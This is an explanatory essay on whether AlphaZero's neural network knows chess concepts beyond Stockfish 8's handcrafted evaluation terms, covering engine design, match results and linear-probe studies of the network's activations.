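# Does AlphaZero know more about chess than the features built into Stockfish, and how could researchers find out?

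## The two chess engines and what the question asks

Nearly every strong chess engine, or chess-playing program, combines an evaluation, which gives a position a number for how well each side stands, with a search, which plays out possible continuations and applies the evaluation to the positions it reaches. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source engine, wrote its evaluation by hand for many years before switching to a learned one. AlphaZero, an engine that the company DeepMind presented in December 2017, uses a neural network as its evaluation. DeepMind supplied only the rules of chess, and the network learned the rest from games that AlphaZero played against itself.

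DeepMind matched AlphaZero against Stockfish 8, which had the most advanced handwritten evaluation at the time, and AlphaZero won. But a match cannot show whether AlphaZero's network contains knowledge about chess positions that Stockfish 8's features leave out. The answer depends on exactly what Stockfish 8 measures, what kind of object the network is, and what we count as going beyond a list of features.

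### Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation

The design is older than any working chess computer. The mathematician Claude Shannon described it in a 1950 paper, quoted in *Chess*, a page of university course notes (Cafiero, 2026). Shannon wrote that nobody has a simple and exact function for the value of a chess position, but that good players estimate it from the pieces, the pawn formation, mobility and so on, and a machine can do the same. He also warned that such principles hold only statistically and that each probably has counterexamples.

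Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, set out the form that this idea takes in Stockfish. The program describes a position *s* by a list of numbers φ₁(*s*), φ₂(*s*) and so on, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results:

*v*(*s*) = *w*₁φ₁(*s*) + *w*₂φ₂(*s*) + … + *w*ₙφₙ(*s*)

Each φ is a Stockfish feature, a hand-coded function of the position. The developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. The whole sum is called the handcrafted evaluation.

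Stockfish 8 lets outside programs read the main terms of this sum. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used them as a catalogue of human chess ideas to look for inside the network, and their descriptions come down to this:

| Term | What it scores |
|---|---|
| Material | The pieces on the board, each with a value that depends on the stage of the game |
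| Imbalance | The mix of piece types, for example a pair of bishops against a bishop and a knight |
| Pawns | Pawn structure: isolated, doubled, connected, backward and blocked pawns |
| Knights, bishops, rooks, queens | How well each piece stands, for example a knight on a pawn-protected outpost or a rook on an open file |
| Mobility | The number of squares that the pieces attack |
| King safety | Enemy pieces bearing on the squares around the king, and the pawns sheltering it |
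| Threats | Hanging pieces, pawn advances that would hit a larger piece, and similar dangers |
| Passed pawns | Pawns that no enemy pawn can stop, with a bonus that grows as they near promotion |
| Space | Safe squares for knights and bishops on the four central files, in a side's own half |

For most terms, the program calculates a score for each side and subtracts Black's from White's. It does this twice, with one set of weights for the middlegame and another for the endgame, because the same fact can matter differently at each stage. A king in the centre of the board, for example, is in danger while the queens are on and useful once they have gone. *Tapered Eval*, an article on the wiki ChessProgramming.org, explains that programmers blend the two scores gradually because a sudden switch would make the evaluation jump from one move to the next.

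The blending rule is short. Debian, the Linux distribution, archives the source code of Stockfish 12, a later version that still carried the handcrafted evaluation, and there the final step amounts to

*v* = *p* · *m* + (1 − *p*) · *k* · *e*

where *m* is the total of the middlegame scores, *e* the total of the endgame scores, and *k* a factor that shrinks the endgame score in endings that tend to be drawn. The phase *p* is 1 when most of the pieces are still on the board and 0 when few are left. In between it falls in a straight line with the value of the remaining pieces. A forum thread, *SF' MidgameLimit & EndgameLimit* on TalkChess, puts the two ends of that line at 15,258 and 3,915 of Stockfish's internal units, again for a version after Stockfish 8.

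Suppose White and Black each have a rook and everything else on the board cancels out. White's rook stands on an open file and attacks ten squares that count towards mobility, while Black's stands behind its own pawn and attacks four. With the constants of Stockfish 12, which differ from those of Stockfish 8, the open file adds 48 units to White's score in the middlegame and 27 in the endgame. Ten squares of rook mobility add 41 and 158, and four squares add 3 and 70, so White's lead in mobility is 38 in the middlegame and 88 in the endgame. White's total advantage is therefore *m* = 86 in the middlegame and *e* = 115 in the endgame. With *k* = 1, the formula gives White 86 at the start of the middlegame, 100.5 at the halfway point and 115 in a pure endgame. It reflects the chess lore that an active rook gains value as the board empties by gradually shifting the weight from *m* to *e*.

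The evaluation is a weighted sum, but a single feature may itself be a small program that computes something nonlinear. In the Stockfish 12 code, the king safety term adds up attackers, weak squares and available checks into one measure of danger, then squares it for the middlegame score, so doubling the danger quadruples the main penalty.

Silver and colleagues note that programmers trust the evaluation only in "quiet" positions, those without pending captures or checks. Before Stockfish applies it, a quiescence search plays out the captures until the position settles. This search runs inside the main search, alpha-beta, which looks for the best line for each side, assuming the opponent also replies with the best move, and skips any branch it can prove irrelevant. Many further rules cut unpromising lines short and extend promising ones. In Silver and colleagues' tests, Stockfish searched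 about 70 million positions a second, against 80 thousand for AlphaZero. Much of Stockfish 8's chess therefore lies outside its evaluation, and researchers who compare AlphaZero with the evaluation alone will credit AlphaZero with discoveries that Stockfish makes through its search and these further rules.

### The AlphaZero network

The AlphaZero network receives a position as an 8 × 8 × 119 block of numbers, like a stack of 119 chessboards. The current position and the seven before it each take up fourteen boards. Twelve of these mark where each type of piece stands for each side, and two record whether the position has occurred before. The remaining seven boards give the side to move, the four castling rights and two move counters. The input has no numbers for mobility, king safety or even the value of a queen.

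Twenty layers then transform this block. Each layer outputs an 8 × 8 × 256 block of numbers, with 256 for each square and 16,384 in all. These numbers are the network's activations for that position. The first layer is a convolution, which computes the new numbers for a square from the old numbers on that square and its immediate neighbours. Each of the other nineteen layers performs two convolutions, adds the result to its input, and sets negative values to zero. A convolution only reaches adjacent squares, so information crosses the board slowly. McGrath and colleagues point out that it takes several layers to compute where a bishop can go along a long diagonal.

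The twentieth layer feeds two outputs, the policy head and the value head. The policy head gives a probability for every possible move, covering 73 kinds of move from each of 64 squares, with illegal moves set to zero. The value head gives the expected result of the game as a number between −1 and 1, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and 1 a win. Stockfish reports its evaluation in pawns. No fixed formula converts one scale to the other, so researchers cannot directly compare an advantage of two pawns with an expected result of 0.6 for the same position.

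During play, AlphaZero combines its network with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of continuations through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows the tree down, favouring moves with few visits, a high probability from the policy head and a good average value from earlier simulations. When it reaches the edge of the tree, the value head scores the new position, and that score enters the averages of all the moves that led there. After the last simulation, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors tend to cancel because MCTS averages many evaluations, whereas alpha-beta search carries the largest error in a subtree up to the subtree's root.

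Training uses the same search. The network begins with random parameters and plays both sides of each game, with 800 simulations for every move. From each position in these games the trainers keep two things: π, the share of visits that the search gave to each move, and *z*, the final result of the game. They then adjust the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − πᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

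The first part pulls the value head's output *v* towards the actual result, the second pulls the policy head's probabilities **p** towards the visit shares, and the third keeps the parameters small. The improved network generates better games, which train it further. In the 2017 work, this loop ran for 700,000 steps and 44 million games of chess, and took nine hours on several thousand specialised processors. McGrath and colleagues trained their own networks for a million steps.

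The second part of the loss trains the policy head to predict in one pass the result of an 800-simulation search. This training may well lead the network to do some of the searching itself, and whether it does is an open question that affects the whole comparison with Stockfish.

### Leela Chess Zero as a stand-in

DeepMind has never released AlphaZero's weights, the parameters that training produced, so only its researchers and their collaborators have been able to examine the network. Everyone else works with Leela Chess Zero (Leela). *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes Leela as an open-source re-implementation of AlphaZero. Its developers train it the same way, through self-play, with a policy head that learns from the search's visit counts and a value head that learns from game results.

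Leela's developers have moved from convolutions to transformers, though, the architecture behind large language models. The Leela network examined in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) has 15 layers and treats each of the 64 squares as a token, the way a language model treats a word or part of a word. A mechanism called attention can carry information between any two squares within a single layer, so Leela can connect the ends of a bishop's long diagonal in one layer, while AlphaZero needs several. Given the engines' shared training, finding that Leela represents an idea makes it more plausible that AlphaZero does too, but finding where or how Leela computes it is weak evidence of where or how AlphaZero would.

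The name "AlphaZero" covers several networks. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times from different random starting points and looked at its reply to the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening. Two of the runs gave around 90 per cent probability to bringing out the knight, the Berlin defence, and the other two gave nearly as much to moving a pawn one square at the edge of the board. They see no great theoretical difference between the two replies, but the split shows that some of a network's preferences are accidents of its training run. A claim about AlphaZero's knowledge is therefore safer if it also holds for a network from a second run.

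### Four senses of "beyond Stockfish's features"

The network could go beyond the handcrafted evaluation in at least four ways, which call for different evidence.

AlphaZero's network could contain a *new quantity*, a property of positions that no Stockfish feature measures. The cleanest test uses two positions that match on every Stockfish feature but differ in this property. If the network distinguishes them for a sound chess reason, it contains information that the features lack.

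How demanding this test is depends on which list of features one uses. The terms in the table above are totals, so two quite different pawn structures can have the same pawns score, and a property missing from the table may still be part of one of the totals. McGrath and colleagues wrote 116 concepts of their own in addition to Stockfish's, but Stockfish 8 already covers many of them. Their list includes the number of isolated pawns, which Stockfish 8 takes into account in its pawns term, and the bishop pair, which its imbalance term rewards. A knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces of higher value at once, is a borderline case because the Stockfish 12 code gives credit for each attacked piece separately but has no entry for attacking both at once.

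The network could instead apply a *new weighting* to familiar quantities. It might measure mobility and material much as Stockfish does but give up more material for the same mobility, or its weights might depend on the position, so that king safety counts for more when the centre is open. A new weighting is easy to confuse with a difference in what the network measures. For example, McGrath and colleagues observe that Stockfish's threats term combines the presence of threats with a judgement of how much each is worth. A network could detect every threat that Stockfish detects, weight them differently, and appear to lack the concept.

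We need a rule to separate weighting from new quantities, because a weight that depends on context amounts to a product of two features, and one could call that product a new quantity. A workable rule is that anything computable from the feature values alone counts as weighting, however complicated the formula. This favors Stockfish, since even a thousand-term formula that no Stockfish developer ever wrote counts as reweighting. But the rule is testable, because researchers can fit the most flexible model possible to the feature values and see what it fails to predict.

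A third possibility is an *internal calculation* that Stockfish leaves to search. Suppose White's queen has just captured Black's, and Black will recapture on the next move. The handcrafted evaluation, applied at that moment, would show White a queen ahead. Stockfish avoids this error because its quiescence search plays the recapture first. AlphaZero has no quiescence search, so its value head may have to score the half-finished exchange. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network must encode some minimal form of look-ahead, meaning computation about future moves inside a single pass. The handcrafted evaluation lacks this ability, but the complete Stockfish engine makes up for it here with search, and few chess players would consider the recapture new chess knowledge.

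Finally, the network's knowledge could be *new to humans*. Schut and colleagues describe two overlapping sets, what humans represent and what the machine represents, and are interested in the part of the machine's set that lies outside the human one. They separate three sources of superhuman play: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not yet have. They count the last two as superhuman knowledge, so a new combination of well-known ideas qualifies, and something can be new to humans without involving any new quantity.

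AlphaZero could know more in one of these four senses without knowing more in another, and vice versa. Chess players know a great deal that was never coded into Stockfish 8. McGrath and colleagues say that even their own extended list falls far short of the knowledge players have built up over centuries. In the minority attack, for example, a side advances two pawns against three to leave the opponent with one weak pawn. Stockfish's pawns term can register the weak pawn once it exists, but none of the terms in the table represents the plan. If AlphaZero's network did represent it, the plan would be a new quantity relative to Stockfish's features, but any serious club player would already know it.

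Another concept on that extended list is the mate threat, which exists when the opponent could deliver checkmate if the side to move passed its turn. Beginners learn to check for this in their first weeks. It falls under two headings because no term in the handcrafted evaluation records it, which makes it a new quantity, and detecting it takes a step of calculation that Stockfish performs by search.

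Stockfish may also contain numbers that are new to humans. No grandmaster ever thought that a rook attacking ten squares deserves 41 units in the middlegame and 158 in the endgame. People chose to count the squares, and tuning helped set the values. So human players did not necessarily know everything in Stockfish's "handcrafted" features, and an idea's absence from Stockfish is only weak evidence that human players don't know it. An argument from a gap in Stockfish's features to superhuman insight therefore also needs evidence about human players.

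### What it means for a concept to be in a network

AlphaZero's network has no line of code labelled "king safety", so researchers must decide when its activations, 16,384 after each layer, represent a concept. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position, such as a mobility score or a function that gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Every Stockfish feature is a concept in this sense. Schut and colleagues define a concept more strictly, as a unit of knowledge that is useful for solving some task and free of irrelevant information. It may concern a sequence of moves as well as a single position. They also assume that a network encodes a concept as a direction in the space of activations, so that moving along the direction means having more of the concept. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and that they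 may miss concepts encoded in other ways.

Researchers call a concept present in a network when a deliberately simple tool, most often a linear probe, can read it from the activations, and they check whether the same tool does worse on the raw input. Showing that the activations contain the information is not enough, because the positions of the pieces determine mobility, mate threats and other such concepts, so the raw input already contains them. McGrath and colleagues cite a theorem of information theory by which no later stage of processing can add to the information in the input. A network's layers can, however, make that information more accessible. An encrypted photograph, for example, contains all the information in the original, but nobody can see the face in it until it is decrypted. Accessibility is a matter of degree, and McGrath and colleagues concede that no threshold divides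 the concepts a network represents from those it does not.

The network may contain a concept without *using* it. A probe finds a correlation, and the activations may track something that accompanies the concept, such as the number of pieces left on the board, which is correlated with much else in chess. To show use, researchers have to change something and observe the effect on the output. Changing the position is difficult because chess concepts are interdependent. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its king. Moving the queen out of danger would expose the king to check, which changes two concepts instead of one. Researchers can instead change the activations directly. This isolates the suspected concept better, but it can put the network into a state that no real position would produce, and its output may then mean little.

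Information can also influence a network's move without determining it. Sandmann and colleagues read off the move that Leela would choose at each layer and found chess puzzles in which a middle layer has the right move but the final output is wrong. About half of these puzzles that end in checkmate are mates in two. Experiments on the activations show that the information in the middle layers still raises the probability of the correct move, so the network uses it, but later layers, which lean towards safer play, outweigh it. A researcher who looked only at Leela's final move would therefore conclude that it had missed the mate, while someone who only probed the middle layers would expect Leela to play it.

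## What match results and games show without looking inside

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2018) reports the full results of AlphaZero's match against Stockfish 8. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds for every move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it had when it won the 2016 season of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the leading tournament for chess programs. AlphaZero ran on one machine with 44 cores and four tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks. It searched about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish searched 60 million.

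The Elo rating scale turns such a score into a difference in strength. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should on average score

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of the available points, with a draw worth half a point. AlphaZero scored 57.45 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 points. Silver and colleagues note that the many draws in high-level chess compress the scale.

### Winning with fewer positions

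An engine can choose good moves by looking at many positions or by extracting more information from each one. AlphaZero looked at a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish. If every extra half-move of depth doubled the number of positions, its search would be about ten half-moves shallower. Something had to make up for that deficit, and the network is the obvious candidate. AlphaZero also won a match that Silver and colleagues ran with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time for AlphaZero, which therefore searched about one ten-thousandth as many positions.

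The network could have made up the deficit in either of two ways, and the score doesn't show which one did. A more accurate value head would judge the end of each line better. A good policy head would keep the search away from bad moves. Silver and colleagues offer the second explanation, suggesting that the network lets AlphaZero concentrate on the most promising variations. Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation has no counterpart to the policy head, because Stockfish uses rules in its search to order and discard moves. Some of AlphaZero's advantage may therefore come from choosing which moves to search rather than from evaluating positions.

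The number of positions each program searches also doesn't measure how much computation it does on each one. A pass through AlphaZero's twenty layers takes far more arithmetic than Stockfish's weighted sum, and some of that arithmetic may amount to calculating moves ahead.

Even if AlphaZero's whole advantage came from its value head, the match result would not show that it uses features Stockfish lacks, because many different evaluations would produce the same result. A version of Stockfish 8 with the same features and much better weights might also be 52 points stronger than the original.

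Even the moves in the games come from the network and the search together, so a move doesn't show what the network alone knows. Silver and colleagues trace the search behind AlphaZero's 30th move in one game through a million simulations. The search explored pushing a pawn to c6 before settling on pushing another to d5.

### Objections to the match

In an earlier match, in December 2017, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest. According to chess24, critics said that Stockfish had an unusual number of cores and too little hash memory, where an engine stores positions it has already searched. ChessBase reports 32 megabytes of hash memory, while the Chessprogramming wiki reports one gibibyte. Critics also objected to the fixed minute per move, which stopped Stockfish from spending longer on difficult decisions. The 2018 match addressed these complaints by giving Stockfish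 its tournament configuration and letting it manage its own time.

DeepMind also tested AlphaZero against two stronger versions of Stockfish. One was a development version from January 2018, close to Stockfish 9, and the other had a strong opening book, a file of prepared opening moves. AlphaZero won both matches by a large margin. According to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, a Chess.com report, the book did help Stockfish, which won a substantial number of games in which AlphaZero had Black. Silver and colleagues attribute some of AlphaZero's losses to the slight randomness they added to its opening moves to keep the two programs from repeating the same games.

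The hardware objection is harder to settle. Stockfish can't use TPUs and AlphaZero was designed for them, so no machine is neutral between the two. Silver and colleagues say one TPU is roughly as fast as a Titan V graphics card, but warn that the designs are not directly comparable. The match in which AlphaZero had a tenth of the time helps, because cutting its time has the same effect as slowing its hardware tenfold. An unfair hardware advantage would have to exceed a factor of ten to explain the result. AlphaZero was therefore very probably the stronger engine, but the match results don't show what its evaluation contains.

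### The same search with a different evaluation

Stockfish's own history comes closer to isolating the effect of the evaluation. In August 2020 its developers added a learned evaluation, an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), to the existing engine and kept the handcrafted one as an option. NNUE runs fast on an ordinary processor because a typical move changes only part of the calculation.

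Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports two tests of the learned evaluation against the handcrafted one. In 60,000 games, with ten seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move, the learned evaluation won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of 92.8 ± 2.1 Elo. In 40,000 games with twice the time and eight threads, the gain was 89.5 ± 2.0 Elo. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports that the engine searched only about half as many positions a second with the learned evaluation. *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* gives a larger gain of about 130 points, but that figure compares complete releases and so includes other improvements.

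The handcrafted evaluation was therefore missing something worth about 90 points at these speeds, though it could have been almost anything. The developers trained the network on evaluations of millions of positions "at moderate search depth", so it learned to estimate in one step what a search would find. Part of the gain may come from approximating a few moves of look-ahead in this way. The network's inputs are basic facts about the position, from which it could have learned new quantities or simply better weights for old ones. Because the network is much smaller than AlphaZero's and of a different kind, the experiment is better evidence of the gaps in Stockfish's features than of how AlphaZero fills them.

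Stockfish's developers removed its handcrafted evaluation in July 2023. The engine lost 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 Elo in three tests of 100,000 games each, according to Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, which reproduces the developers' note on the change. These tiny losses don't measure how much chess information the features carry, because by then Stockfish used them only in positions that a large difference in material had nearly decided, where their speed outweighed their inaccuracy. The developers also wrote, more tellingly, that they had kept the old code partly in the hope that it would suggest further inputs for the network or improvements to the search, and that over five releases it never did.

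Features chosen by people have since returned as inputs to Stockfish's neural network. In announcing Stockfish 19, the current version, the developers credited new pawn-pair features with added strength and said they had dropped some threat features as redundant. People still help choose the inputs to a small, fast network, but training determines how much each one counts.

### Stockfish against Leela

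Leela beat Stockfish 52.5–47.5 in the TCEC final of early 2020. A few months later Stockfish won the rematch 53.5–46.5, with 23 wins to 16, as the grandmaster Matthew Sadler recounts in *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*. Stockfish still had its handcrafted evaluation in both matches. Leela's network presumably didn't lose chess knowledge between April and July, so the winner of a match is a poor guide to which evaluation contains more knowledge.

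Stockfish is ahead in 2026. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes April ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, a gap at which Stockfish would be expected to score about 77 per cent against Leela. Their direct matches have been closer. Stockfish won the 2025 TCEC final 57.5–42.5, almost exactly AlphaZero's score against Stockfish 8, and won the November 2026 TCEC Cup final by a single point, 12.5–11.5. Leela didn't reach the main final in 2026, where Stockfish beat a newer engine, Reckless, 59–41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. But *Chessformer* (2026), on the transformer design that Leela now uses, reports that Leela finished first in several elite tournaments that included Stockfish.

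These results no longer compare handcrafted with learned evaluation, since both engines now have a learned one. The two evaluations also aren't independent, because the Stockfish developers trained version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions that they had rescored with a strong Leela network. Some of what AlphaZero's method discovers has therefore already passed into Stockfish, but as network parameters rather than readable features.

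### Networks that play without search

A network can also play on its own, most simply by choosing the move its policy head rates highest. McGrath and colleagues describe AlphaZero as superhuman only in combination with MCTS, and the detailed measurements come from other networks. Sandmann and colleagues entered Leela's policy in a tournament against versions of itself that stop at earlier layers. The full 15-layer network reached 2268 Elo, while the version that stops after the tenth layer reached 1055 and the one that stops after the fourteenth reached 1670. On the chess site Lichess, the full network's rating ranged from 2099 to 2306 depending on game speed.

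Other searchless networks have done better. The 270-million-parameter transformer that DeepMind presented in 2024 reached a rating of 2895 in blitz games on Lichess, although it looks one half-move ahead by examining the position after each legal move and picking the best. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a later Leela network, BT4, as grandmaster-level on its policy head alone. In the paper's own test, however, BT4 won all five games against a player rated a little over 2100. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) cautions that such ratings depend on the pool of opponents.

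The contribution of search is clearest when the same network plays with and without it. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), an engine was rated 1,658 using its policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Increasing the searches from 10,000 to 100,000 added only 137 of those points.

A network that plays without search might still calculate a few moves ahead within its layers, which would raise its rating just as better positional judgement would. A high rating without search therefore doesn't prove that all the network's strength comes from knowledge of positions.

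Part of the strength may also come from remembering familiar patterns. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) say in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* that DeepMind's transformer, which they rate at 2750, drops closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank. Remembered patterns might not apply after the shuffle, though general chess principles should. The test did not include AlphaZero or Leela, so the result is only a reason for caution about them.

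### What Sadler and Regan saw in the games

Games are more informative than scores because each move hints at what the engine values. Sadler and Natasha Regan, a women's international master, analysed thousands of AlphaZero's games for their book *Game Changer* (2019). DeepMind's announcement of the full results, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), quotes them at length. Sadler says that AlphaZero's pieces swarm around the enemy king, and that it maximises the activity of its own pieces while restricting the opponent's. It also seems to value material less, giving some up early for gains that come only much later.

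A new weighting of the features, with less weight on material and more on mobility, fits this pattern best. In the match paper, Silver and colleagues interpret the sacrifices as a sign of a more fluid evaluation that depends on context. Under the rule adopted earlier, that would still be a weighting if the features record the context.

Search could also explain AlphaZero's sacrifices. If the search finds that the material comes back, the engine isn't valuing material any less. Sadler's point that the compensation is long-term counts against this explanation, but not decisively, because at 60,000 positions a second AlphaZero can search nearly 11 million positions in three minutes.

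*Game Changer* also highlights AlphaZero's habit of advancing pawns on the flanks, often towards the enemy king. This habit is harder to classify. A pawn beside a castled king can take squares away from it for the rest of the game. Stockfish 8's king safety term already covers the pawns around a king, so AlphaZero may just give more weight to a danger that Stockfish also measures. If the pawn helps only by restricting the king in an endgame thirty moves later, AlphaZero seems more likely to be measuring something Stockfish doesn't. AlphaZero would play the same pawn move in either case, so we can't tell which it was from the game record.

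Neither habit is clearly new to humans. Grandmasters were sacrificing material for activity and pushing pawns at castled kings long before computers played chess, and Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, was pleased that AlphaZero's dynamic style was "much like my own". But Regan says that AlphaZero's analysis differed even from top grandmaster play, so any novelty may lie in when it uses these ideas and how far it takes them.

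Selection is also a problem. DeepMind published 210 of the games against Stockfish, along with a list of 20 chosen by Sadler, and commentators tend to notice long-term sacrifices in won games. To show that AlphaZero gives up material more readily than Stockfish, researchers would have to start both engines from the same positions and count how often each sacrifices material, including in games it fails to win.

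### Openings and accidents of training

Openings allow a more systematic comparison with people, because centuries of human games are on record. McGrath and colleagues measured how varied the choice of first move is by its entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of each move. White has 20 legal first moves, and a network that finds them all equally likely has an entropy of log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. AlphaZero started there and ended training at about 2.8 to 3.0 bits, as much variety as seven or eight equally likely moves would give. Human players went in the opposite direction, from 0.33 bits in the early records, when nearly everyone advanced the king's pawn, to 1.87 bits, or between three and four equally likely moves.

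So AlphaZero didn't retrace human history, but its higher entropy doesn't show that it has broader knowledge. Some of the variety may come from the random noise that the trainers add, to encourage exploration, to the searches its policy head learns from. The entropy of human play also reflects fashion. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero discovered the common human openings by itself and played them often, which is not evidence that it knows something people don't.

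Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of McGrath and colleagues' paper, contributed a qualitative analysis of AlphaZero's play. A player of his strength can recognise ideas that no program has been written to detect. But he has to describe them in concepts that chess players already share, so this kind of commentary is better for finding human knowledge in AlphaZero than for finding anything new.

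In the Ruy Lopez, one of McGrath and colleagues' four networks gave the Berlin defence a probability of 92.8 per cent, while another gave it 5.5 per cent. Silver and colleagues found that independent training runs of AlphaZero reached similar playing strength. If that also holds for these four, equally strong networks can disagree almost completely about a position that grandmasters have studied for generations. A playing habit observed in one AlphaZero, as by Sadler and Regan, might then be missing from another, with no effect on the match score.

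## Testing whether Stockfish's features can be read from the network

McGrath and colleagues examined the activations in AlphaZero's network directly, since its moves are ambiguous evidence of what the network contains. For each concept, such as Stockfish's mobility score, they calculated its value in many positions and measured how well a simple formula could recover that value from the activations in a single layer. They repeated the test for every layer and at many stages of training.

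### How the probes work

McGrath and colleagues took the positions from 100,000 games picked at random from the ChessBase archive of human play. For each position, they recorded the network's activations and calculated the terms of Stockfish 8's evaluation, Stockfish's total score, and the 116 concepts they had written themselves. They removed duplicate positions and drew 100,000 of the rest to train each probe, 30,000 to choose its settings and another 30,000 for the final test. For yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the player to move is in check, they made sure half the examples were positive. Some of these concepts are rare, so the smallest training set had only 50,363 positions.

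Each probe is a linear formula,

*g*(**z**) = **w** · **z** + *b*

where **z** is the list of 16,384 activations in one layer, **w** is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies every activation by its weight and adds up the results. For a yes-or-no concept, the sum then passes through the function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a probability.

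Training a probe means finding the **w** and *b* that minimise

(1/*N*) Σ (*g*(**z**ₙ) − *c*ₙ)² + λ‖**w**‖₁ + λ|*b*|

where *c*ₙ is the true value of the concept in position *n*. The first part is the average squared error. In the second, ‖**w**‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the weights, ignoring their signs. This penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, so the finished probe is sparse, meaning that it relies on a small share of the activations. The number λ sets how heavy the penalty is. McGrath and colleagues tried several values for each probe and kept the one that worked best on the positions set aside for that purpose. AlphaZero's own parameters stay fixed throughout.

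The probe is a sparse linear formula because a more powerful model could compute mobility from the locations of the pieces, and its success would reveal nothing about AlphaZero. Such a simple formula can compute little about chess by itself, so if it succeeds, the network must have done most of the computation.

For concepts with a range of values, the score on the test positions is

*r*² = 1 − Σ(*c*ₘ − *g*ₘ)² / Σ(*c*ₘ − *c̄*)²

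where *g*ₘ is the probe's prediction for position *m* and *c̄* is the average value of the concept. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always answers with the average scores 0. An *r*² of 0.75 means that the squared errors are a quarter as large as they would be if the probe always gave the average, so a typical error is half a standard deviation. If Stockfish's scores for the test positions had a standard deviation of two pawns, the probe would typically be off by about one pawn. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues rescale the accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1.

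A high score is hard to interpret without a baseline. One baseline is the raw input, and another is a network whose parameters are still random. The random network is needed because the input has 7,616 numbers and each layer has 16,384, so even a random transformation of the board gives a probe more numbers to predict from. McGrath and colleagues also trained probes to predict random targets. These probes scored zero everywhere, as expected if no information leaks from the training positions to the test positions.

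The results for each concept form a grid, with layers along one side and training steps along the other. McGrath and colleagues call it a what-when-where plot, which shows what the network learns, when in training it learns it, and where in the network. Layer 0 is the raw input and step 0 is the untrained network, so two edges of the plot serve as baselines. Where the scores rise well above both edges, training has made the concept easier to read.

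Every probe used the same positions from human games, so any change in score must come from the network. However, using human games means that the test includes few of the positions that AlphaZero reaches often but people rarely reach.

### What the probes found in AlphaZero

Stockfish's total score is very hard to read from the network until after 16,000 training steps, when its *r*² starts to climb. By 64,000 steps, *r*² exceeds 0.75 after ten layers, and it levels off at around 128,000 steps. The scores for many other concepts begin to improve at about 32,000 steps, roughly 3 per cent of the way through training. They then rise steeply over the early layers and usually stop rising after about the tenth. A second training run from a different random start gave similar plots, so these results are less likely to be accidents of training than the network's preference for one reply to the Ruy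 Lopez is.

The individual concepts behave in quite different ways:

| Concept | How well the probes read it from the trained network |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | *r*² above 0.75 after ten layers |
| Capture of the opponent's queen is possible | High accuracy, built up over the early layers |
| Opponent threatens mate in one | Accuracy keeps rising throughout the network |
| Stockfish's threats term | Fairly low, with a peak in an early layer |
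| Stockfish's imbalance term | Readable in early layers but not in the last |
| Number of pieces one side has | Easy everywhere, even from the raw input |
| Pawns on the same colour of square as the bishop | Low even at its best |

The timing fits changes in how AlphaZero played. In the 2022 journal version of their paper, McGrath and colleagues report that the 32,000-step version of AlphaZero won all 100 games against the 16,000-step version. The 64,000-step version then beat the 32,000-step version 79 times, with 20 draws and one loss. Kramnik studied these games before he saw any other results. He thought that the 16,000-step network evaluated material crudely, that the 32,000-step network had corrected this, and that the next improvement was mainly in king safety. The policy head also adopted standard opening moves between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps. This doesn't prove that the concepts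 caused the improvement, since almost everything about the network was improving at the same time.

AlphaZero learned without human games or Stockfish's features, so an *r*² of 0.75 for Stockfish's total score is impressive, and it shows real overlap between what the network computes and what Stockfish's programmers wrote down. It may show less about the finer points of the evaluation, because material dominates the total. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, estimated how much each term contributes to the handcrafted evaluation of Stockfish 14.1. Material accounted for 57 per cent of the variation, king safety for 9 per cent and mobility for less than 4. The shares in Stockfish 8 will differ somewhat, especially on human games. Still, a probe could do well on the total by picking up material and a few other large terms while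 missing most of the small ones, so the scores for individual terms are more informative.

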